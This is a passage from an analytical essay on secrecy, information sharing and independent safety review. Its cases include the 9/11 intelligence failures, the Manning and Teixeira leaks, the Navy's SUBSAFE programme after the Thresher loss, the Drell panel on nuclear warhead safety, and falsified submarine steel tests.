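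The NRC had a good reason to delay announcing the result of the mock attack, since an immediate announcement might have helped a real attacker. That reason does not apply to information about the glovebox. When the NRC finally described the spill publicly, it explained the unsealed filters, the drains and the pit in a few paragraphs, without describing the guards, alarms or locks. Those paragraphs would have been of little use to a thief, but another company could have used them to check its own equipment.

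However, openness would probably not have prevented the spill. The NRC licensed the building in January 2004, seven months before the policy began, and the company's own staff had seen the yellow liquid. Publishing more of the NRC's files would not have made supervisors investigate a report they had already dismissed.

### Rules for conflicts between safety and security

In 2010 the IAEA advisory group that had written INSAG-7, on Chernobyl, published *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24). The report distinguishes safety, which deals with accidents, from security, which deals with deliberate acts such as theft and sabotage. Both aim to protect people and the environment, and some measures serve both. A strong containment building, for example, holds in radioactive material after an accident and also protects the reactor from attackers.

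Other measures bring safety and security into conflict. A barrier that delays attackers can also delay staff trying to reach a failing machine or escape a fire. Guards may take positions from which their gunfire could hit safety equipment. The group therefore recommended planning safety and security together. It wrote mainly about power plants but thought every kind of nuclear facility needed this coordination. It also noted that safety and security may need to manage information differently.

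The United States had already made a similar principle compulsory for power reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which followed a series of security orders issued after September 11, included the rule as 10 CFR 73.58. Under the Commission's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, a plant must assess how a change could harm safety or security before making it. This covers physical alterations, new procedures, maintenance and restrictions on access. If staff find a conflict, the plant must tell the appropriate people and act to keep both safety and security adequate, according to FindLaw's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*.

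The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015), a voluntary guide to the rule, recommends that people with security knowledge review changes proposed by operators and engineers, and that plants also examine security changes for effects on safe operation. For example, engineers might park a trailer where it blocks a guard's view, or guards might put a barrier across a route that operators need during a fire.

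### An example of the two-way check

Suppose a power plant's security staff propose a locked gate between the control room and a pump house to delay attackers. The fire plan requires an operator to reach the pump house and close a valve by hand within 20 minutes. This currently takes 14 minutes, 6 for the walk and 8 for the valve, and the gate could delay the operator too. These figures are invented, but the guide recommends checking for this kind of problem.

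On an ordinary day, the gate adds 3 minutes, for a total of 17, which is within the limit. During an attack, the route crosses an area where guards may be shooting, and the operator has to wait 10 minutes for an escort, which brings the total to 27 minutes and over the limit. A reviewer who considered only ordinary days would have approved the gate, even though attackers might well start a fire.

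The safety reviewer could suggest giving every operator a key, but this would not make the route safer during an attack, and an intruder could steal a key. A valve that operators can close from the control room would solve the timing problem, but its digital controls might give hackers a new target, so security staff would have to check it too. Until the new valve is ready, the plant could postpone the gate or keep an operator in the pump house.

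The rule would not have required such a check in Erwin. It came later, applies to power reactors, and governs changes that a plant makes. The "Official Use Only" policy was the regulator's decision about documents at two fuel factories. But the NRC could have asked a similar question in 2004 about who used its inspection reports to improve safety or challenge its decisions, and what those people would lose without the reports.

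Some remedies were already available. In December 2004, in a licensing case about the Erwin plant, Zobler (2004), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, proposed a protective order that would let the parties use withheld documents without publishing them. Barton and Whitfield later asked the NRC to notify congressional staff promptly of any serious incident it kept from the public. Redaction could serve residents and other companies, but it does not fully address the worry about combining harmless facts, because a reviewer who reads one document at a time may not notice what several reveal together.

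## US intelligence sharing before and after September 11

In 2000 and 2001, American intelligence agencies failed to combine what they knew about two men whom the CIA had identified as suspected terrorists. The men entered the United States under their real names and later helped hijack an airliner in the September 11 attacks. The government then made secret information easier to share. In 2010, an Army private used that easier access to copy about 250,000 diplomatic cables.

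### What the CIA knew about two of the hijackers

In January 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi had gone to Kuala Lumpur for a meeting of suspected terrorists. It learned that month that Mihdhar had a US visa, and in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. The readers included managers, analysts, junior staff and officers on loan from the FBI. Yet nobody put the two men on the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists until late August 2001.

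One FBI officer on loan to the CIA did try to tell the bureau about the men's travel. The officer drafted a message on 5 January 2000, but nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The same day a CIA officer reported in a cable that the FBI had received the information. The inspector general could not establish whether the FBI had, and found no sign that anyone checked. The report blames overwork, unclear responsibilities and bad management. There were also so many readers that each could easily have assumed someone else had dealt with the matter.

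The 9/11 Commission found four more chances in 2001. In January, an informant shared by the CIA and FBI identified a man in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship *Cole*. This connected Mihdhar to a senior al-Qaeda figure. The FBI agent working with the informant did not speak his language, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate. The agent later received the reports that the CIA sent to other agencies, but the identification appeared only in more detailed internal reports that he could not see. The commission describes the two men as friends, so hostility between their agencies doesn't explain this failure.

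In May 2001 a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the commission calls "John", reread the old cables and concluded that something bad was going to happen. But he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not ask whether the men were in the United States. CIA officers tended to watch a region, while FBI agents followed a person or a case from beginning to end. When the CIA lost track of the men after the Kuala Lumpur meeting, the officer on the case moved to other work and was no longer responsible for following up when the cable about Hazmi's flight arrived in March 2000.

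### The New York meeting and the "wall"

On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst, "Jane", showed three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to agents in New York who were investigating the *Cole* bombing. They asked why the pictures had been taken and where the rest were. Jane knew only what she had found in reports from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The reports linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the New York agents already knew from an earlier case. She did not tell the agents about the reports because they carried a warning not to share their contents with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office.

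A CIA analyst at the meeting, "Dave", knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, but nobody asked him what he knew. He later told investigators that he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information, while Jane said she had assumed he would volunteer anything useful. Mihdhar got a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

The warning on the NSA reports was part of "the wall", a set of rules that separated the FBI's intelligence investigations from its criminal ones. The government could get a warrant to watch a suspected foreign agent without showing probable cause of a crime, and the wall was meant to stop prosecutors from using such warrants to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases. This aim was reasonable, but the rules had become complicated. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's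 Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) lists procedures from 1995, later restrictions, and new requirements from the court that approved the warrants.

By August, misunderstanding of these rules was doing more damage than the rules themselves. John had asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to review the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight, and the next day immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had re-entered the country in July. Jane asked the New York office to find him, but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response.

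An agent on the *Cole* case wanted to join the search. Jane told him that the wall excluded him because he was a criminal investigator, and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission concluded that Jane had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* investigation, and the NSA had already agreed to share its information with criminal investigators. Instead the FBI gave the search to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he was still making routine checks on 11 September.

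The commission thought the FBI might have found the two men if it had assigned more people and taken a different approach, though it would also have needed luck. Agents could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, which might have derailed the plot.

Another case that month shows that information could reach a senior official and still not help. FBI agents in Minneapolis were investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who wanted to learn to fly a Boeing 747 despite knowing little about flying. Immigration officials had arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agent on the case suspected a hijacking plot, but FBI headquarters left this suspicion out of its message to other agencies and would not let Minneapolis send its fuller report to the aviation authorities. The director of the CIA received a briefing entitled "Islamic Extremist Learns to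 Fly", but he regarded the case as an FBI matter and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. The FBI's acting director had apparently not heard of the case.

### From need-to-know to a duty to share

The 9/11 Commission criticised the need-to-know rule for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also thought the rule gave too much weight to the risk of a leak and too little to the benefits of sharing. Agencies felt they owned the information they collected, and the commission wanted them to feel a duty to make it available.

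It proposed separating the information in a report from how an agency obtained it. Each report would begin with the most shareable version that was still meaningful, so that as many people as possible could read it. Anyone who needed more could ask, and the system would grant or refuse access under set rules and record the request. Agencies would keep their own databases but let staff at other agencies search them. This would have helped in June 2001, because the New York agents needed to know that Mihdhar had a visa, not how the CIA had found out.

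A commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had criticised government secrecy on broader grounds four years before the attacks. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot know. About two million officials and another million people in industry could classify information, and outside nuclear matters no statute defined what they could make secret. The commission proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the benefits of disclosure and to leave information unclassified if there was significant doubt about whether it needed protection. Most secrets would lapse after ten years unless officials renewed them. The commission argued that the government could protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall.

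Moynihan's commission mostly examined what the public could see, but some of its evidence is about people inside government. The opening chapter of its report quotes a 1970 Pentagon task force that thought classifying technical information could do more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review. In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan adds that officials accustomed to secrets may ignore information that isn't secret. American agencies received the results of a 1960 survey of a thousand Cubans, which found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. The following year the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which was supposed to start a popular revolt against him. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified.

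Congress did not adopt most of the Moynihan Commission's ideas, as a witness told legislators about twenty years later in testimony published by Unredacted. The 9/11 Commission had much more effect. The Center for Public Integrity reports that a 2004 law created a director of national intelligence, a national counterterrorism centre and a programme for sharing information about terrorism.

The results were mixed. In *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), the record of a March 2011 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, senators credited better sharing with helping to stop a plan to bomb the New York subway. But Senator Susan Collins, who had co-written the 2004 law, also described failures that sounded much like those before September 11. A counterterrorism task force had not told the Army that Major Nidal Hasan was communicating with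 a known terrorist suspect. Hasan was later accused of killing 13 people at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas.

### Manning and the diplomatic cables

One product of the new approach was Net-Centric Diplomacy, a database of State Department cables. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the department set it up in 2006 and connected it to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's worldwide network for information classified up to "secret". Hundreds of thousands of people could use SIPRNet, and passwords protected only some of its contents.

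Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, downloaded about 250,000 of the cables, copied them onto compact discs and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. Senator Collins said Manning did this in less than two months and also took some 90,000 intelligence reports. Many of the cables had nothing to do with Iraq.

Collins asked how an analyst could have had access to the cables. Patrick Kennedy of the State Department answered that the department could not decide which lieutenant or private in 65 agencies should see which cable, so it relied on each agency to control its own people's access. Thomas Ferguson of the Defense Department said that commanders in the war zone had accepted the risk because troops needed to find and move information quickly. Both explanations are reasonable, but together these choices meant that nobody was checking whether the people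 reading the cables needed them for their jobs.

The controls that might have caught Manning were also missing. Defense Department officials had worried mainly about outside intruders. By the time of the leak, the department had installed monitoring software on about 40% of its systems in the United States but not in Iraq, where the mix of different computers made installation difficult. Collins contrasted this with her credit card company, which could spot an unusual purchase almost instantly.

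Strict need-to-know rules would have kept most of the cables from Manning. But the cables could have been shared widely without putting them in one large database open to everyone on a network. Over the same period, the State Department sent out 2.4 million cables through other systems, about ten times as many. In its written testimony, the department says it distributed cables according to profiles of the needs each agency had reported.

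The department disconnected the database from SIPRNet after the leak but kept these other channels open. The Defense Department disabled copying to discs and drives on about 88% of SIPRNet computers. On the rest, it introduced strict controls, such as requiring two people to take part in copying.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) observed that more than 99.9% of classified documents do not leak. That figure suggests that sharing had not failed completely, but it doesn't measure harm. A single document can expose an informant, and 250,000 cables can damage relations with many governments even if they are a small fraction of all classified documents.

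### Executive Order 13587

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011), requires every agency that uses classified networks to appoint a senior official to oversee both the sharing and the protection of information. Each agency must also run a programme to detect "insider threats", meaning people who misuse their authorised access. A task force had a year to write binding minimum standards for these programmes, covering matters such as audits and user monitoring. The order prohibits using the new measures against disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

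The order calls for agencies to share information as well as protect it, but it does much more to ensure protection. The insider threat task force assesses agencies' programmes, and the defence secretary and the NSA's director jointly assess technical safeguards. A steering committee reviews both sharing and protection and reports to the president every year, but the order does not require agencies to look for information that someone should have passed on and didn't. An agency that followed the order carefully would therefore be better at catching another leaker like Manning than at finding another unsent message like the one about Mihdhar.

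Nor did the order end large leaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of documents from the NSA itself.

### Teixeira's supervisors

In April 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who had been posting classified information on the chat platform Discord for months. Much of it concerned the war in Ukraine. Teixeira had a top secret clearance because he helped maintain computer networks for an intelligence unit.

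The Air Force Inspector General published an investigation that December. Colleagues had seen Teixeira looking at intelligence he did not need for his work, and had once seen him writing some of it down. Supervisors told him to stop. Between them, three people in his chain of supervision knew of as many as four suspicious incidents, but they did not give security officials the full details. Some held back because they thought the officials might overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of the three had reported what they knew, officials would have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months.

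Teixeira's supervisors had a warning and treated it as a minor local matter, as the supervisors at Erwin did when they heard about the yellow liquid. Ferguson had described a similar problem to the Senate in 2011, saying that the military had not trained supervisors well enough to recognise worrying behaviour, and that some who did recognise it were afraid to act because doing so might reflect badly on them.

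The inspector general also criticised the unit for giving its computer staff weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. Feynman's soldiers at Los Alamos needed to know what their calculations were for to improve their methods, but someone who keeps a network running doesn't need the latest intelligence from Ukraine. The inspector general thought the briefings went beyond what the staff needed and made colleagues less sure when to question someone's need to know.

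### Who is punished for leaking and for withholding

The 9/11 Commission noted that officials risked criminal and administrative penalties for sharing intelligence but none for failing to share it. Under those rules, an official may have reason to withhold a report that the country should want shared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing a report to another agency has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harmful leak and a 1 in 100 chance of preventing an equally harmful attack. The country should want the official to share it. But if the report leaks, investigators can find out who released it, and that person may lose their career or go to prison. If the official withholds it and an attack follows, investigators may never discover that the report would have helped. If sharing it prevents an attack, probably nobody will know.

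The penalties in the best-known cases fit this account. A military court sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison, of which she served about seven before President Obama shortened the sentence. A federal judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years. By contrast, the CIA rejected its inspector general's recommendation that an outside board consider whether to hold individual officers accountable for failures before September 11, including the failure to run a working watchlist programme. In a 2007 statement reproduced by Small Wars Journal, the CIA's director said that his predecessor had rejected the board in October 2005 and that he saw no reason to reverse the decision. He argued that the officers had worked extremely hard with inadequate resources and that nobody had accused them of misconduct. The Washington Times (2007) reported that congressional leaders criticised the agency for not rebuking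 a single employee, and that the agency published even a summary of the findings only under pressure from Congress.

However, leakers are not always punished. Moynihan wrote in 1997 that almost everything was secret, much of it got out, and "there were no sanctions for disclosure". He was exaggerating, but his commission's opening chapter also describes senior officials who leaked anonymously to win policy disputes or test public reaction. Heavy penalties fall mainly on junior people who disclose a great deal, such as Manning and Teixeira. The commission's chapter also suggests that weak punishment can increase secrecy, because officials who can't deter leaks may instead classify more information and clear fewer people to see it.

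Fear of punishment also explains only part of what went wrong before September 11. It may have influenced Jane, who believed the rules required her to exclude the *Cole* agent, and Dave, who thought he was not allowed to answer questions. It does not explain the failure involving the January 2000 message, whose author was trying to share the information. The inspector general blamed overwork and confused responsibilities, which fits that failure better. The theory is harder to reconcile with the behavior of Teixeira's supervisors, who suspected him of mishandling secrets but were too lenient with him, even though the penalties for leaking were severe. Perhaps they could easily imagine what a full report would do to his career and could not yet see the harm he was causing.

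The difference in visibility seems better supported than the difference in punishment. The Moynihan Commission criticised the billions of classified pages and the great expense of secrecy, but the public had not blamed a disaster on secrecy, and Congress mostly ignored the commission. After the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies within about three years. The Air Force disciplined 15 people over the Teixeira case, including some who had failed to pass on what they knew, but only after the documents had spread across the internet.

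### Audit logs, role-based access and searchable indexes

After Manning's leak, a Markle Foundation task force argued that the government should better control how people used information rather than share less of it. It recommended audit logs that nobody can alter, active checks for changes in behaviour, and finer control over who may see what.

An audit log records who opened, searched for or copied a document. Defense Department officials told the Senate committee, in answers quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that simply knowing about the monitoring deterred people from deliberate misuse. That is plausible, but they gave no figures, and the monitoring did not deter Teixeira. Logs helped investigators reconstruct what he had searched for, including the word "leak" after news of the disclosures broke, but had not prompted anyone to stop him in time. A log can also reveal a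 failure to share, because it shows who had read a warning and might have acted on it. The insider threat programmes, however, were designed to detect people sharing too much.

Role-based access limits people to information that matches their job, and usually lets a supervisor approve exceptions. It would have kept an analyst in Iraq from reading most of the world's diplomatic cables. In 2011 the Defense Department planned to give every SIPRNet user an identity card by the end of 2012, and expected to take longer to decide which information each role should see. Those decisions are harder than issuing cards because someone has to predict what each role will need. The wall had limited access in much the same way. The *Cole* agent knew a lot about al-Qaeda and had experience finding suspects, but the FBI had classed him as a criminal investigator, so Jane shut him out. A quick way to request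 an exception would have helped him more than a better list of roles.

A searchable index shows that a document exists and whom to ask about it, without showing its contents. In June 2001 Jane's search of an intelligence database turned up the NSA reports but nothing about Mihdhar's visa, because the CIA had not circulated its reports on him. If an entry had stated only that the CIA had travel records on Mihdhar, she would have known to ask Dave about them. In 2009 the director of national intelligence directed agencies to let cleared staff discover what information existed and request it.

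An index creates a security risk, because the existence of a file can be a secret. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow until his arrest in 2001, searched the bureau's computer system for signs that it suspected him. An agency can leave its most sensitive files out of the index, but then other people's searches will miss them too. There is little public evidence on how well the 2009 directive worked. The directive could help someone like Jane, who was already looking for information on Mihdhar. It would have helped less with the 50 to 60 people who had read the cables about him and needed to be told clearly who should act on them.

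## US submarines and nuclear weapons: secret programmes with independent review

The US Navy assigns safety duties by name, whereas none of the 50 to 60 people who read the CIA's cables about Mihdhar had a clear duty to act on them. Since a submarine sank in 1963, a Navy safety programme has made separate officials responsible for whether each boat is watertight, and any of them can stop it from going to sea. The Navy still keeps much about its submarines secret, including how deep they can dive. American nuclear weapons laboratories also review each other's secret work, although an outside panel found in 1990 that the government had failed to address some known hazards for more than a decade.

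### The loss of USS Thresher

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the flooding. Spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

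Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. Secrecy doesn't explain why it sailed anyway, since the people repairing it had the test results. The shipyard needed a rule that would keep the submarine in port after a result like this.

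### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and in June 1963 it created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. The programme's only purpose is to keep water out and to make sure that a flooding submarine can get back to the surface. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Each submarine has a set of books that lists the structures and components SUBSAFE covers, so a shipyard can't decide halfway through a job that the rules don't apply to a particular valve.

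Every item inside this boundary needs "objective quality evidence", such as a weld form or a pressure test result, signed by the person who did the work. Without it, Sullivan told Congress, the Navy cannot certify a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Los Alamos, by contrast, had trusted Louis Slotin's judgement and asked for no written plan. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine, and anyone who later opens a certified system must document the work and show that they restored it properly.

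The Navy splits responsibility between three offices. Programme managers build or overhaul the submarine and answer for its cost and schedule. Engineers called the technical authority set the requirements and decide whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality office audits everyone, including contractors and the Navy's own headquarters. Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of the three offices can halt the process until the problem is resolved, and the official must discuss dissenting opinions before approving anything. Many of the submarine's designers and senior managers go on the trials, which gives them a personal stake in its safety. The Navy reviews the submarine again afterwards.

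The three offices are less separate than an outside inspector would be, because they all belong to the same headquarters. In 2003 the audit office was in the directorate whose head certified overhauled submarines. The system also weakened over time. In the mid-1980s a group of senior reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals. The Navy made the audit office a separate organisation only in 1985, 22 years after Thresher sank. The Navy now requires annual training in which staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

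Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about thirteen more by October 2003, when Sullivan testified. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy counts Scorpion separately because it had not been through SUBSAFE certification, and because the evidence suggested a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. The first reason is fair for judging whether certified submarines sink, but it also shows that the programme had not reached every boat after five years. The second depends on how investigators interpreted an accident that no one survived.

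Even with Scorpion included, the fall in losses is much too large to be luck. But SUBSAFE probably doesn't explain all of it, because the earlier period includes much cruder boats from the First World War era.

### The comparison with NASA

NASA does far more of its work in public than the submarine force. On 1 February 2003, its space shuttle Columbia broke up on the way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. Reporters knew about the strike while Columbia was still in orbit, and managers discussed what the crew should say if asked about it at a press conference.

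The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organisation as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted photographs of the damaged area, but managers decided the strike was harmless long before the engineers had analysed it. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but its safety staff had said little, and their offices got much of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to oversee.

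The board compared NASA with SUBSAFE and with Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion. The shuttle programme controlled both its engineering and its safety reviews, and could waive requirements fairly easily. A submarine programme manager needs the agreement of both the technical authority and the auditors. Naval Reactors, which had accumulated 5,500 reactor-years without an accident, encouraged minority opinions and told managers that if nobody disagreed, they had to find the weaknesses themselves. It had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, while NASA had no similar training for new engineers on any of its own accidents.

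The board's comparison is good evidence that openness to the public does not produce safety discipline. NASA's engineers had no secrecy rules to overcome, but their doubts had little effect on the managers who could have acted. The comparison doesn't show that secret organisations tend to be careful, because the board did not discuss secrecy and picked the Navy programmes for their good records. The Soviet reactor industry is a clear example of a secret organisation that wasn't careful.

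The Navy was also willing to show outsiders how it checks its submarines. A NASA team examined SUBSAFE closely between July and December 2002, according to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). The exchange's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), finished six weeks before Columbia was lost, describes plans for NASA staff to observe a certification audit. Like the ciphers Kerckhoffs wanted, SUBSAFE doesn't depend on keeping the method secret, because a foreign navy would learn nothing useful about the submarine from knowing who signs a weld form.

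### What the Drell panel could see

Von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* recounts that in spring 1990 the nuclear weapons laboratories advised the Air Force to remove SRAM-A missiles from bombers kept ready for take-off. That May, Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe. Testimony from the directors of the three laboratories undercut this claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The House Armed Services Committee then asked three physicists for an independent review. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel, which also included Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Foster, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design American warheads.

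The energy secretary promised the panel his department's full cooperation. The panel's members received formal briefings, inspected a submarine base and a bomber base, and wrote about individual weapons in a section classified as Secret Restricted Data, a category for nuclear weapons information. They must have had clearance for some of the government's most sensitive technical secrets. The public part of their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), still explains the hazards and the faults in the review process in detail.

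A warhead contains ordinary high explosive next to radioactive material. If a fire or crash sets off the explosive, it can spread plutonium over about a hundred square kilometres, and in the worst case it could start a nuclear explosion. Under a standard dating from 1968, an accident must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear detonation. Modern weapons meet this standard with two switches called strong links. One closes only when it receives an operator's code, and the other only when it senses motion that matches the weapon's flight. Tests suggest that each fails in fewer than one in a thousand accidents, so if the failures are independent, both fail in fewer than one in a million. A third part, the weak link, is designed to break early in a fire and disable the warhead.

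Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, had developed this system in 1972. By 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had it, and only 25% had insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident.

### Sixteen years of warnings

The SRAM-A warhead was among those without the modern electrical system. Since 1974 people had warned repeatedly that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing near a loaded bomber, could scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Government reviewers also criticised slow progress on safety in 1985 and 1988. The missile stayed on alert until June 1990, when the defence secretary withdrew it after the danger became public. Publicity seems to have prompted the withdrawal within weeks, after sixteen years of classified warnings had failed to do so, although the end of the Cold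 War also made the missile easier to give up.

This is the strongest evidence in either programme against relying on secret review. The reviewers had the information, but the officials who received their warnings could delay acting on them without having to explain why to anyone outside. In fairness to those officials, no American accident had caused a nuclear explosion, and none had scattered plutonium since 1968, when bombers stopped flying on alert with nuclear weapons.

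The panel thought the reviewers were also in a weak position. The armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the two joint groups concerned with its safety, and most of their members reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired a more senior committee whose members included two-star officers, which the panel called a career-threatening conflict of interest. It recommended "red teams" to look for dangers in every weapon. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could serve on its team, and in a dispute the team could go directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. The designers would have to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

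The Navy's new Trident II missile shows what was at stake in these disputes. Its designers had chosen the more sensitive explosive in 1983 because the safer kind is heavier for the same energy. Using the safer kind would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, accepting smaller explosions, or losing perhaps 10% of the range. They had also arranged the warheads around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. A safer propellant would have reduced the range by less than 4%. The panel wanted the government to reconsider these choices with better data before building many more of the weapons, though it did not call the choices wrong.

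Members of Congress who favoured a ban on nuclear testing also asked Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, for his own assessment. The laboratories had made warhead safety their main argument against a ban that year, so they had a reason to emphasise the dangers, and one of the panel's three members had run a laboratory. According to von Hippel, Kidder and the panel nevertheless agreed about the existing problems and the quickest ways to reduce them. They disagreed about whether to develop completely new designs, which would have needed many more tests. Because Kidder and the panel had different sympathies, their agreement gave members of Congress who couldn't check the calculations a much better reason to believe the shared findings.

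The Federal Register's *Renewal of the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2000) confirms that the government set up a committee the panel had recommended, to advise the two secretaries on safety, security and control. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the military retired several weapons in the early 1990s and improved others, but kept some that missed the standard because it considered them too important to lose. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, in large part because weapons had been retired. Production of the Trident II warhead stopped at about a third of the planned number, but Scheber (2025) attributes this to the closure of a plutonium factory and an arms reduction initiative, so it shouldn't be credited to the panel.

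### How two weapons laboratories check each other

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so designers could no longer check a calculation by exploding a weapon. Los Alamos and Livermore came to depend much more on each other's criticism. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how this works. The two laboratories use different computer codes and models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. If they get similar answers about a warhead, both have more confidence in the result. If they don't, they work out why, and usually learn something about the physics.

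Under a process that began in 2008, each laboratory's director gets an assessment of his laboratory's weapons from a team at the other laboratory. The team runs its own models and reports directly to the director who requested the assessment. He considers its findings and his own designers' reply before writing his annual letter on the state of the stockpile. Since 2003 the law has also required a red team, with members from all three weapons laboratories, to challenge each year's assessment.

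In an earlier and more extensive exercise in 1996 and 1997, two separate teams re-examined the whole design and test history of the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The exercise was thorough, but the laboratories replaced it with smaller reviews that they found less cumbersome.

This kind of review needs a second group of experts who can see nearly everything. Livermore could not run its own calculation of a Los Alamos warhead from a sanitised summary like the one Dr. Chen received in RAND's example. The government pays for two laboratories and accepts that more people could leak the design, but it doesn't have to show the design to the public.

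The benefit depends on the laboratories staying different, because teams with the same blind spots will miss the same flaws. In 2015, some observers worried that the two were becoming too similar, because the government was encouraging them to share codes and many staff were moving between them.

The National Academies called peer review at the laboratories healthy and robust, but found gaps. Los Alamos and Livermore had little written guidance on when to hold a review or what to do with its findings. Sandia, which has no rival with the same expertise, used outside experts less than its own rules required. Rivalry could also hinder review. When two teams competed to design a new warhead, they had no chance to criticise each other's ideas before presenting them to officials, which reduced the value of the exercise and left deep resentment.

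### The falsified steel tests

From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel for submarine hulls. The Navy Times' *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs* reports that she did this for at least 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. The steel was meant for 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). A judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. The Department of Justice announced that her employer, Bradken, which had bought the foundry in 2008, paid $10.9 million to settle the government's claims.

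The fraud began in the year the Navy strengthened its audits and continued for more than three decades. SUBSAFE relies on signed records, and Thomas was falsifying them. An auditor who compared her results with the Navy's requirements would have found nothing wrong, because she had changed the results to meet them. Several offices could review the same certificate without adding much protection, since they all depended on one laboratory. The company selling the steel owned that laboratory, so the person testing the steel lacked the independence the Navy expected of its own reviewers.

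Secrecy probably had little to do with this, because publishing the certificates would only have spread the false numbers. A second test of the metal would have been much more useful. The foundry made roughly 480 productions for the Navy over the period, or about 15 a year. If another laboratory had retested one at random each year, it would have had about a 50% chance of picking a falsified one each time, and a 97% chance of picking at least one in five years. This assumes that Thomas spread the fraud evenly over the period and that a retest would have caught it, but even a much less reliable check should have found the problem within a decade or so.

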